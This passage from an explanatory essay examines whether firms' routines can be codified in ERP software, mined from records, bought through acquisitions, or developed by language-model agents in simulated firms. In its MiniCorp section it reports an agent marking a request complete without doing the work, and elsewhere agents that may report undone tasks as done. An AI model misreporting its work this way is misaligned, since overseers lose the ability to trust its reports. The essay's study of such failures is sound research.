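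The access limit played a smaller part. Visitors saw the cards and cords but not the years of questioning that taught people to use them. Yet GM had far better access than an ordinary visitor and still took decades. The case offers little evidence about the storage limit, since GM had plenty of people to share the learning.

An AI system with recordings from NUMMI might have worked out Toyota's unstated rules faster than Spear and Bowen did. At Trenton, it could also have read every suggestion the day workers submitted it. But, as with Lincoln's bonus, the workers would still have had to decide whether to trust the company.

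## Can routines be written into software or recovered from a firm's records?

General Motors installed Toyota's cord without getting the behaviour that made it useful. Companies take a similar risk on a larger scale when they buy enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which hard-codes the steps of ordinary business. Suppliers such as SAP and Oracle sell much the same package to thousands of organizations, so if the software contained a good routine, any firm could buy it. The software also records each step, and process analysts and AI developers now use these records to try to work out how a firm operates.

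### One order through an ERP system

Without ERP, the sales, warehouse and accounts departments often keep separate records, and people reconcile them by phone or spreadsheet. An ERP system gives the departments one shared database. It divides each transaction into fixed steps, and each step requires certain data before the next can begin. The supplier provides standard steps, and the buyer can change its own practice to fit them or pay programmers to change the software.

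Suppose a customer orders 40 pumps. Officially, a clerk enters the order, the software checks the customer's credit and the stock, the warehouse ships the pumps and records the shipment, and the accounts department sends an invoice, all without anyone needing to make a phone call.

On Monday morning the software shows 25 pumps in stock and rejects an order for 40. The clerk knows that the warehouse doesn't enter the night shift's output until midday, so she phones the foreman, who counts 45 on the shelves and puts 40 aside. She enters an order for 25 pumps straight away and another for 15 after lunch, and all 40 leave on the same truck. Every entry follows the official procedure, but the database now shows two smaller orders from the customer instead of one for 40, and it has no record of the call.

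A manager who discovered this might tell the warehouse to enter its output immediately. That could be an improvement, but if the foreman waits because somebody tests the night shift's pumps in the morning and a few fail, the clerk would sometimes sell pumps that don't work.

Brian Pentland and Martha Feldman criticized this approach in *Designing Routines* (2008). They argued that managers often design an artifact, such as a form, a rule or a piece of software, and hope it will produce the pattern of action they want. But the pattern depends on what people do with the artifact, which includes working around it. They therefore advised designers to think first about the actions they want and how those actions connect. Software still strongly influences behaviour, since the clerk could not simply enter 40 pumps, but its designer did not intend her to split the order.

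### Birmingham and Lidl

Birmingham City Council, one of the largest local authorities in Europe, replaced its SAP system with Oracle's in April 2022. It had planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes but then altered the software to suit its own. A custom component for matching bank payments to accounts did not work properly, so staff had to match many payments by hand, and the council struggled to produce reliable accounts. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, criticized the management of the project, including the decision to start using the system before it was ready.

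Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) puts the project's cost at £128.1 million, 6.4 times the plan, which implies an original budget of about £20 million. It also says the failure helped bankrupt the city. The council declared in 2023 that it could not balance its budget, but the software was not the main reason, because the council also faced equal-pay claims that it then estimated at up to £760 million.

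Oracle won a contract worth nearly £10 million to help repair the system. The commissioner responsible for the second attempt to install it was among five who left in November 2026 after finishing their work, according to Pravda.ru's *Five of seven Birmingham City Council commissioners depart*, a source to treat with caution. This report is weak evidence that the new version works.

The German supermarket chain Lidl began replacing its own stock-management software with an SAP system in 2011 and gave up in 2018. It told employees that it could not reach the original goals at a reasonable cost. German newspapers estimated that it had spent about €500 million. They also reported that Lidl valued its stock at the price it had paid, while SAP's standard software used the retail price. If Lidl pays €1 for a jar and sells it for €1.50, 10,000 jars are worth €10,000 by the first method and €15,000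 by the second. Converting one figure into the other is easy, but every part of the software that relies on the value of stock must use the same method. Lidl kept its method and had the software changed.

Both organizations tried to make a standard product fit their existing practices and found it harder than they had expected. But large software projects also fail because of poor management, and a retailer's accounting method is hardly tacit knowledge. Lidl could state its rule in one sentence, and the difficulty came from how many other things depended on it.

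The US Department of Veterans Affairs has had similar trouble with a system for patients' health records, which, like ERP, replaces local practices with common ones. It signed a $10 billion contract in 2018, paused the rollout in 2023 and raised the contract's ceiling to $27 billion in 2026. The department's explanation for the increase includes "extensive site-specific customizations", according to FedScoop's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*. Connections to other systems had also grown from about 60 to about 190, according to FedScoop's *‘I’m not here to declare victory’*. Oracle, which now owns the original contractor, gave other reasons, such as delays during the pandemic and more than twice as many simultaneous users, so nobody can attribute the whole increase to local routines.

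### What happens to firms that adopt ERP

Failures like these attract more attention than uneventful rollouts, so they are a poor guide to the average result. Andrew McAfee (2002), in *The Impact of Enterprise Information Technology Adoption on Operational Performance*, followed an American high-tech manufacturer that installed an ERP system without making other major changes to its processes. Its performance in filling orders fell sharply after the switch, but within months it was better than before.

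We would expect this if employees had to learn new cues and work out new arrangements with one another. But they may also have been correcting errors in the data or the software, and we cannot tell from one company how common the pattern is. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), Lorin Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou used a larger sample to compare firms that had bought SAP's system with firms that had not. They found that adopters generally did better on a range of financial measures. Adopters' business performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation, although the stock market valued them more highly. The study did not have enough later data to measure the long-term effect, and firms that were already well run may have been more likely to buy the software.

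Many firms put the official part of a routine into software and benefit from it, so the evidence does not support a general claim that routines are hard to codify. Firms do seem to need a period of practice first, much as the Indian textile mills needed months of help to establish new meetings and responsibilities.

### Process mining

Once the software is running, its records can show where people depart from the official process. Process mining methods reconstruct a process from an event log, a list whose lines each give a case (such as an order), an activity and a time. A program groups the lines by case, sorts them by time and counts how often one activity directly follows another.

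Suppose a firm's log records ten orders. In seven of them, somebody enters the order, checks the customer's credit, reserves the stock and ships it. In the other three, somebody reserves the stock before checking the credit. Since the two middle steps occur in either sequence, a simple algorithm leaves their sequence open but places both after entry and before shipping. It can draw this as a diagram and compare it with the official procedure. If the rules require a credit check before any reservation, staff broke them on three of the ten orders.

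An analyst can then look at which customers and employees were involved and how long the orders took. This is much better evidence of what people do than the manual is, and it would be hard to collect by watching thousands of orders. But it doesn't explain why they do it. The three exceptions might be mistakes, or favours to old customers whose credit nobody doubts.

In the pump example, process mining would find nothing unusual, because the two orders in the log both followed the rules. The phone call, the foreman's count and the morning test left no entries. The times are also misleading, because the warehouse did not record the night shift's output until midday. The firm could recover much of this by recording its phone calls and putting a camera over the shelves, but somebody would still have to realize that the call explained the two orders. A routine that depends on what the foreman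 feels with his hands would need a different kind of recording.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

AI could help recover routines from a firm's records because it can process calls, emails and images as well as tidy event logs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will make local knowledge much easier to centralize. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge of "time and place" is scattered among people and often impossible to articulate.

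Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The question is who should own the cafés. Each party decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and expects a share of the profit that depends on what it adds to every group that could form. Let v be what a little more effort by one manager is worth when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. If headquarters owns and coordinates both cafés, the same effort is worth λv. If she owns her café, she could still get αv from it without headquarters, which strengthens her bargaining position. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

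λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

The fractions come from the profit-sharing rule. With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even at a somewhat lower λ.

The result changes if, following Hayek, a café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. Owning the second café then adds nothing when headquarters deals with the first manager, because the second manager's knowledge is missing. The λ on the left of the inequality becomes 1, and local ownership is better as long as the manager can achieve anything alone. If AI lets headquarters obtain the knowledge, the original inequality applies again and central ownership may be better.

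Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI recovers know-how from a firm's records. It makes existing documents easier to search and use, extracts know-how from transcripts and other records of skilled people at work, and finds patterns that no person had noticed. They mention Walmart, whose central analysts can use sales data to learn things about customers that once only a shopkeeper would have known. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

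The model shows what follows if knowledge becomes transferable, but not how much of a routine will become transferable. It assumes that each manager holds local knowledge separately, and it rules out any partnership between the two managers that excludes headquarters. It therefore leaves out knowledge that consists of what two colleagues expect of each other, like the crane operator's signals. Walmart's sales data are a good answer to the access limit, at least for knowledge about customers, but they don't address the matching limit.

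The café manager may also stop cooperating. She gains less from learning if headquarters can copy what she learns, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. She might also keep some of what she learns out of the records, as the cutters in Sialkot hid the benefits of the new die from their employers.

### Buying the archives of failed companies

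AI developers are already paying for records of how companies work. When Spirit Airlines, an American discount carrier, closed in May 2026, it put its internal data up for sale. Google won the auction in August with a bid of $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor, which supplies training data. Google told Axios that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models" (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Micro1, a smaller supplier, then offered $12.5 million (Shao, 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*). A bankruptcy judge approved the sale to Google on 17 November (CNA, *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*).

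The Spirit Airlines archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* also lists 30 million lines of code and data on aircraft operations, inventory and the workflows of several departments. A Mercor spokesperson said that such records "show how real work gets done".

SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups close down, has arranged nearly 100 smaller sales in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. Micro1 claimed in a court filing that it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, though it did not name the sellers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told *Wired* that AI laboratories want this material because experts hired to simulate office tasks had failed to reproduce the disorder of a real company. Infobae's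 *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), which relays the interview, also reports that Anthropic says it does not buy workflows from companies that are still operating.

Foody sells such data, so he has an interest in calling it valuable. The purchases show that developers expect to learn something about office work in general. Google has not said that it wants to run an airline, and $10 million would be a remarkably low price for the ability to run one. The messages may explain how Spirit's staff rearranged crews after a storm, but they are unlikely to capture a mechanic's feel for a worn part.

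Protecting employees removes more of the record. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health data, drug-test results, and safety and disciplinary records. The safety records would have been among the best evidence of how the airline responded when a routine failed. A third party must also remove names while preserving the links between particular emails, support tickets and changes to code, according to HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI*. If it gives each person one label throughout, a model could still learn who knew what, for example that everyone took fuel questions to one person. Without consistent labels, that information would be lost.

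An archive also contains only the decisions people made, so it cannot show what would have happened if they had chosen differently. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for building a simulated firm run by AI agents.

### Finding the right file in a drug company

Even when a firm's records contain the information a job requires, someone has to find it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how well agents (language models that use tools over many steps) do this. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, removing identifying details and rewriting the documents. They gave each agent an employee's position and access to the files that employee could see on a certain date, which numbered 775 for some positions.

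Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned real events at the company into eight tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change or assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks had 72 marking criteria between them. For each task, each expert selected the files they thought it needed, usually about nine. Three agents, based on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each did every task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for 192 runs in total.

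| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed once it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records opened per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The agents did worse with the full set of files mainly because they more often missed the evidence. When they missed it there, they still passed about 23 per cent of the criteria. If they had found it as often as they did in the experts' selections, their pass rate would have been about

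0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23% ≈ 78%,

slightly above what they achieved with those selections. This suggests that the extra files did little harm once an agent had found the right ones. The comparison is not conclusive, because the evidence that agents managed to find among hundreds of files may have belonged to the easier criteria.

The experts did not always know what a task required, either. For one task, an expert at first left out an excerpt that all 14 criteria depended on. Hua and Lian noticed and had the expert add it before the runs. In another task, about defending a validation study, the agents passed 65.7 per cent of the criteria with the experts' files and 78.7 per cent with all the files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had omitted related records that helped to make sense of that evidence. Switching from one expert's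 selection to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 percentage points on average. People who had done this kind of work for a decade could disagree about which documents it needed, or forget an essential one, much as Nelson and Winter would have expected.

The size of the main effect is uncertain because the study used only eight tasks from one company. The 95 per cent interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6. GPT-5.6 Sol marked most of the criteria and was also one of the agents tested. Human experts rechecked 240 of its marks without knowing which agent had done the work, and agreed with nearly 94 per cent of them. Hua and Lian concluded from this check that the model showed no sign of favouring itself.

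The design also leaves out unwritten know-how. Before the runs, two other reviewers checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and Hua and Lian filled the one real gap. Drug companies have to document much of their work for regulators, and all eight tasks ended in a written document, so the records were probably more complete than a pump maker's would be. The agents also worked with files that nobody was changing, and they had no colleagues to ask when they could not find the right document, as an employee probably would have done.

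## Can a buyer obtain routines by acquiring the firm that has them?

Google bought Spirit Airlines' records after the airline had stopped flying. A company that buys a working firm gets its records along with its equipment, its customers and, at least at first, the people who can explain the records. If routines consist largely of people's habits and what they expect of one another, buying the firm should be the surest way to obtain them, because the buyer doesn't have to copy them.

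In a footnote to the chapter that follows *Skills*, Nelson and Winter asked how much would change at a plant if one very large corporation sold it to another as a working unit. They suspected that the memory of a corporation with many sites may exist mainly at those sites. If so, the plant should run much as before under its new owner. They said the question matters for economic policy but did not pursue it.

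### Cotton mills that changed hands

Sales of Japanese cotton-spinning mills provide evidence from one industry. Between 1898 and 1920, 73 deals involved 95 plants, some of which changed hands more than once. Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues (2015), in *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability*, matched government records of each mill with its owner's accounts. The records give the weight of yarn each mill produced, its price, and how many days the mill ran, so the researchers could separate how well a mill spun from how much its owner used it and what the yarn sold for.

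Before the first deal, the mills that were later bought were no worse at spinning than the buyers' mills. The younger ones had newer machines and, on the days they ran, made about 9 per cent more yarn from the same inputs. But they ran for an average of 301 days a year, compared with 324 for the buyers' mills. Their owners earned 16 per cent on the capital shareholders had paid in, while the buyers earned 27 per cent.

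The acquired firms had been weak at selling their yarn. When demand was slow, the large trading houses bought mainly from spinners they already knew. Other firms had to store their yarn or sell it to traders who might not pay. In the years before an acquisition, unsold stock and unpaid sales came to 7.8 per cent of a target's output. Under the new owner, they fell to 3.2 per cent in the first three years and later to 2.3 per cent.

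The acquired mills also became better at spinning. On the days they ran, their output from the same inputs rose by about 4.5 per cent in the first three years and by 13 per cent in later years, though the early gain was only marginally significant. The return on capital, which had averaged about 7 per cent, rose by 6 percentage points at first and by 9 in the longer run. Prices for comparable yarn hardly changed, so the higher return was not just the result of the buyers gaining power to charge more. A measure based on revenue, installed machines and the number of workers, as in most surveys, would have put the long-run productivity gain at 34 per cent, mainly because it would also have included the effect of running the machines more.

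The buyers chose which mills to buy, and some of those mills might have improved without being bought. Braguinsky and colleagues found no clear improvement before the sales, and the acquired mills gained about 9 per cent relative to the mills their buyers already owned. These findings make that explanation less likely, but the researchers still advise caution about concluding that the acquisitions caused the gains.

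The mills' ability to spin evidently survived the change of owner, consistent with Nelson and Winter's suspicion. But the know-how that made the difference seems to have passed from the buyers to the mills they acquired, rather than the reverse. The buyers got good machines and a working shop floor, and supplied the ability to keep them busy. Part of that ability was their relationships with traders. Firms with a prominent trader on the board or among their main shareholders had less unsold or unpaid yarn than other firms. The five most active buyers all had such connections, as well as a formally trained engineer in charge, which few firms had at the time.

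### What happens when two teams have different names for things

American evidence on takeovers is less encouraging. *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, by Weber and Camerer, cites work by Ravenscraft and Scherer that compared acquired businesses with similar ones that had not changed hands. The acquired businesses' operating income averaged 11.5 per cent of assets before the takeovers. Afterwards it was about 3 percentage points lower than the comparison suggested it should have been.

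Mergers can fail for many reasons, such as overconfident executives or employees who resist the change. Weber and Camerer isolated one reason in a laboratory. They gave two students the same 16 pictures of offices. The "manager" described eight of them in a set order, and the "employee" had to pick them out. Both earned more if they finished quickly, and they swapped roles after every round.

The first round took 249 seconds on average. One pair at first described a picture as three people looking at charts on two computers, and gave details of their clothes and hair. After several rounds the manager only had to say "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". By the twentieth round, the average pair needed 48 seconds.

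The researchers then merged pairs. A member of one pair became the manager of both their old partner and an employee from the other pair, and the fourth person dropped out. The first round after the merger took 130 seconds on average. The newcomers took 146 seconds, but even the old partners, who already knew the code, took 114. The manager was now also spending time explaining things to the newcomer. In one session, the manager kept telling a newcomer to look for coffee mugs, while she wanted to know whether there was a cupboard at the back, which was how her old pair had referred to the picture.

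All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds than the original pairs had been in their last five. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person was not the cause. On the other hand, the merged firm needed only three people instead of four. The pairs had averaged 52 seconds in their last five rounds, so with a quarter fewer people to pay, the merged firm would break even at

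52 × 4/3 ≈ 69 seconds.

It reached that level in the sixth round, though its average never returned to 52 seconds in the ten rounds it played.

Before the merger, the participants saw both pairs' times and predicted the average time for the ten rounds after it. Their average guess was also 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. Participants also tended to blame one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, employees from the acquired pair rated their former manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8, although the researchers had chosen the acquiring pair at random.

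This is the matching limit in a very simple form, since participants lacked only the other pair's names for the pictures. It is also mild, because members could hear at once when a description had failed, and a code for 16 pictures takes only a few rounds to rebuild. Two real firms have far more conventions to reconcile, and may not discover a misunderstanding until a customer complains. Some participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, which might have helped. Weber and Camerer suggested testing such remedies in later experiments.

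### The people who leave

Unlike the participants in the experiment, employees of a real firm can take a job elsewhere, and buying the firm does not give the new owner a right to keep them. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census Bureau records to follow the employees of high-tech start-ups that other companies acquired between 1990 and 2011. He left out the founders and compared each worker with a similar person the same buyer hired in the ordinary way that year. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that an early version of the study found that 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 per cent of the ordinary hires.

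When people leave a team, the loss may be greater than the share of members who left. A team of nine has 36 pairs of colleagues. If three people leave, the remaining six form only 15 pairs, so the team has lost a third of its members but 58% of its working relationships.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, also found much higher turnover among acquired staff. They studied two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies, using a collection of more than 30 million résumés.

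Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in who buys their firm. In his data, acquired workers were much more likely to leave when the two firms were very different, but ordinary hires were not. One interviewee said the buyer's internal processes, language and rules "took months to learn".

The buyer did not choose these workers individually either, so some departures may be dismissals. But Kim found that the best-paid people left at a higher rate, as he expected if people with good alternatives were resigning. However, a buyer trying to save money might also dismiss its best-paid staff first.

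Buyers try to prevent departures by offering shares that employees receive in full only after three or four years, and by restricting them from working for competitors. These terms give people a reason to stay, but little reason to teach anyone what they know. Nelson and Winter pointed out that how well a departing employee trains a successor depends partly on whether the employee wants the training to succeed. The new owner also takes over the firm's written contracts, but employees may not trust it to keep the informal ones. If Lincoln Electric were sold, for example, its workers would have to decide again whether to count on a bonus that no formula determines.

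Employees who leave after an acquisition may compete with the buyer. After the drug company Eli Lilly bought Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology firm, most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left, according to Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*. Many former employees used what they knew to start companies nearby, some of which competed with Lilly.

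### Leaving the firm alone or absorbing it

A buyer can reduce these risks by changing as little as possible, so that colleagues stay together and their signals and unspoken bargains can continue. Disney did this when it bought the animation studio Pixar in 2006. The consultancy Cultural Savvy credits Disney's leaders with preserving Pixar's creative autonomy and integrating the two companies only selectively. It presents the deal as an example of success, so one cannot tell from it how often this approach works. Disney had also distributed Pixar's films for about a decade and knew the studio far better than most buyers know their targets.

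Leaving an acquired firm autonomous has drawbacks too. If the Japanese buyers had left their new mills alone, the mills would probably have gone on piling up unsold yarn. A buyer that stays out of the firm's operations also doesn't learn how to carry out the routines it profits from, so if the people who run them leave, it has no one of its own who can take over. Integration lets the two firms share know-how and remove duplicate jobs, but it breaks up some of the working relationships the buyer paid for.

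Kim found that acquired employees were more likely to leave and start their own companies if the buyer had moved the start-up to its own location. This is consistent with integration driving people away, though buyers may move the firms they already find hardest to manage. As a middle course, a buyer can put the acquired team into one of its own business units but keep the team together. *Acqui-hires*, a study of firms bought mainly for their staff, found that buyers tended to do this when a team had disruptive know-how, and to disperse the team otherwise. Founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer's choice did not suit the type of know-how.

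The damage from integration can take years to appear. Nelson and Winter describe a firm whose pay gradually falls behind that of other firms. Its staff become less able and less motivated, but the product deteriorates too slowly for anyone to connect the decline to pay. A buyer that moves an acquired firm onto its own, lower pay scale could make the same mistake, and its accounts would at first show only the savings.

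### Hanwha in Philadelphia

The South Korean group Hanwha bought its Philadelphia shipyard for $100 million in December 2024. Like the Japanese spinners, Hanwha knew more about the business than the firm it bought, so it was acquiring a site, a workforce and a place in the American market more than a superior routine. The yard was then producing fewer than two ships a year. In August 2025 Hanwha announced a $5 billion investment plan to raise output to as many as 20 a year. It has sent experienced staff from Korea to train the American workers.

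Ownership gives the Philadelphia yard access to a template that other American yards lack, but the template is across the Pacific. Hanwha's shipping business ordered a liquefied-gas carrier through the yard in July 2025, with much of the construction planned for the group's yard in Geoje, South Korea. Philadelphia could therefore deliver more ships under its name before its workers have learned to build them. A better measure of whether the routines have moved would be the hours of labour Philadelphia needs for successive ships of the same type, with the Korean share of the work counted separately.

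### Buying firms to run them with AI

Some investors now buy service firms to automate part of their work. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has backed companies that acquire businesses such as call centres and IT-support providers. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-services firms, and agreed to place some of its own staff in those firms.

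These buyers, like the Japanese ones, bring a new way of working to a functioning firm. They also need what its employees know. Nelson and Winter mention an employee who remembers important customers' first names and favourite pastimes but has never written them down. An accountant may know which client's figures always need a second look. An owner can record calls and read files that an outside software supplier might never see, which eases the access limit. But employees who expect the software to replace them have a reason to leave or to withhold such details.

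Higher profits at these firms would not show that AI had taken over their routines, because an owner can also raise profits by charging more or by cutting staff whose absence customers notice only later. A convincing test would measure the quality and quantity of the firms' work for several years and compare it with that of similar firms that had not been bought. It would also need to count how many of the original employees were still there to correct the software's mistakes.

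## What happens in organizations staffed by language-model agents?

The accounting and IT-support firms that investors buy to automate still have employees who can correct the software. Researchers have set up other organizations in which language-model agents do most of the office work from the start. These organizations have no existing routines to recover, so if Nelson and Winter were right, the agents would have to develop their own. Some experiments place a single agent among scripted colleagues, others let a group of agents run a simulated firm, and a few give agents real customers and money. A real shop is a harder test, but a simulated firm produces better records, and researchers can rerun it from the same starting point.

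### One agent in a simulated office

In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software start-up with a code repository, shared files, a task tracker and a chat program. They wrote 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and finance, and divided each into checkpoints worth points. Some tasks required the agent to ask a colleague for information. In one finance task, for example, it had to find the right finance director and get him to settle ambiguous questions.

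In the first version of the study, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24 per cent of the tasks. In a later version Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent. It scored 39.3 per cent on a measure that also rewards partial work,

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Working backwards, the agent earned about 48 per cent of the available points on an average task (2 × 39.3 − 30.3). Much stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the scores are a record of what agents could do in 2024 and 2025.

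Xu and colleagues tested one agent at a time, although some press reports described the start-up as a company staffed entirely by AI. A language model also played the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities, but they were there to answer the agent's messages rather than run the company. The company's websites could be reset to their original state. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent can do office tasks, as the WorkWorlds study did with a drug company's files, but no group had the opportunity to develop routines.

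### MiniCorp

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues came closer to a working organization with MiniCorp, a simulated online seller of products such as phone chargers. GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, including chief executive, supply lead, demand lead and quality engineer. Each role had some business data to look after and a list of decisions it could propose. The researchers prescribed no procedures, deadlines or document formats, and left the agents to organize their work by email and chat.

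Every agent could see the same data, but they had different powers. For example, the quality engineer could detect a faulty batch, but only the supply lead could propose holding it back. At the end of each simulated week, the software applied the decisions the chief executive had approved and worked out how customers and competitors responded. Competitors could change their prices and advertising, and products with strong recent sales appeared higher in search results.

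Zeng and colleagues counted 30,248 work items. Of these, 58 per cent were unfinished work from the previous week, 31 per cent came from a colleague's message or interruption, and 11 per cent came from an agent's own plan for the week. About three in four new items therefore came from a colleague. The researchers think this resembles the way work arrives in a real company. It suggests that the agents were responding to one another, though the large share of unfinished work could also mean that they were slow to finish things.

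The agent acting as chief executive rejected 29 per cent of proposals about restocking and logistics and 25 per cent of those about advertising and prices, but only 13 per cent of those about quality problems. Nobody had told it to be stricter about spending. In each of the six categories of work, agents completed at least 80 per cent of items without sending a message. The categories add up to 26,476 items, although the paper says that it classified all 30,248.

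To test the firm's responses, the researchers created ten problems, such as a supplier that shipped many defective units, and ran each one twice for eight weeks. They counted a run as a success if an agent proposed the right response and the chief executive approved it. Eleven of the 20 runs succeeded, and in another four the firm did part of what was needed.

Two of those successes are doubtful. During a seasonal fall in demand, the right response was to leave advertising and prices alone. The firm did so both times, but only because its agents were deadlocked. Excluding these two runs, it succeeded in 9 of 18.

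In some of the other cases, the agents did something together that one agent alone would probably have missed. For example, six products were marked out of stock although the warehouse had them. The supply lead noticed this in the first week but didn't have the power to put them back on sale. It wrote to the demand lead, which had that power and could see the same data but was working on something else. The demand lead restored all six. After reading the records, Zeng and colleagues judged that another agent's contribution was essential in four of the ten situations and useful in two more.

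Communication also failed in ways familiar from human offices. Once, the supply lead found 19 out-of-stock products on sale and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent back detailed replies full of data and marked the request as complete, but paused none of the products. When the firm faced four urgent problems at once, its agents passed the wrong priority to one another. Both times they worked on the most conspicuous problem and neglected the one that was getting worse.

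The agent in charge of product listings developed a useful practice that its instructions did not mention. It used search and sales reports to rewrite titles to match what buyers typed. In week 11 of a longer run, it found that customers who searched for a "45w power adapter fast charge for pixel 9" were especially likely to buy, and added most of that phrase to a charger's title. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 while the price stayed at $24.95. Other things may have changed that week, but a researcher could measure the title's effect by returning the simulator to an earlier state and replaying the week with the old title.

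The agents did not work out that a new seller might have to lose money on advertising at first. In one 26-week run, the researchers told three of them to tolerate such losses, and the firm spent about $1,700 on advertising and made $1,913 after paying for it. Without that advice, an identical firm spent about $50 and lost $7. Neither the profit nor the loss accounts for refunds, written-off stock or overheads, and each setup was tried only once.

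The main weakness of MiniCorp as evidence is that its customers are software. Zeng and colleagues checked that the market reacted to price cuts, shortages and advertising much as studies of real markets predict, but they had not yet checked whether this holds under different starting conditions. Two runs per situation are also too few to tell a reliable ability from luck, and in five of the ten situations the firm succeeded once and failed once. The researchers themselves judged which messages had mattered, and a second group reading the same records might disagree.

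### Memory over a simulated year

An organization that remembers by doing needs a way to carry experience from one week to the next. Agents often rely on written notes for this, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, describe TaskWeave, a system that gives a whole firm a shared memory. They used it to simulate a year at a software company with 15 agents in three departments.

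TaskWeave divides a yearly goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. When an agent finishes a task, the system stores the result with a record of who produced it and which earlier results it used. Agents can look these up before starting related work, and managers take account of what went wrong when they make later plans.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six models tested, the firm completed 87 per cent of its weekly checkpoints on time and almost 99 per cent eventually. It met 82 per cent of its monthly goals on time and 93 per cent eventually. GLM-4-Flash, a weaker model, completed only 58 per cent of its weekly checkpoints on time, and Llama 3.1 could not produce plans structured enough to score.

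These rates depend on the firm's own summaries of its work, which another language model compared with a checklist. If an agent reported a task as done without doing it, as MiniCorp's demand lead did, this method might count it as a success. All six models also used the same shared memory, so comparing them does not show how much the memory helped.

The lessons a firm records may also influence how it develops. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a technology company from 1990 to 2040 and made it record lessons at each of nine stages. Three versions of the company recorded lessons mainly about markets and buyers, and changed their business at every stage. A fourth recorded only rules for testing ideas and changed its business three times. It ran small trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product, yet it received the highest average score for the historical stages.

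Ghosh warns against trusting these scores, because in each run one model was both player and judge, and it already knew how the real history had turned out. In two of the four runs, the model played the entire company and the judge in a single conversation. In the later runs, the model had probably also seen records of the first. The link between lessons and behaviour is therefore still an untested hypothesis about organizations of agents in general.

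### Project Vend

Since 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves from the beginning and acted as the wholesaler, although *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as a business run with no human input.

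In the first phase the shop lost money. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

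Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes much better results. The business now rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. The researchers also gave it a procedure that required it to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes and compares such procedures to "a kind of institutional memory". Since the researchers changed several things during the same period, the results do not show how much the procedure contributed.

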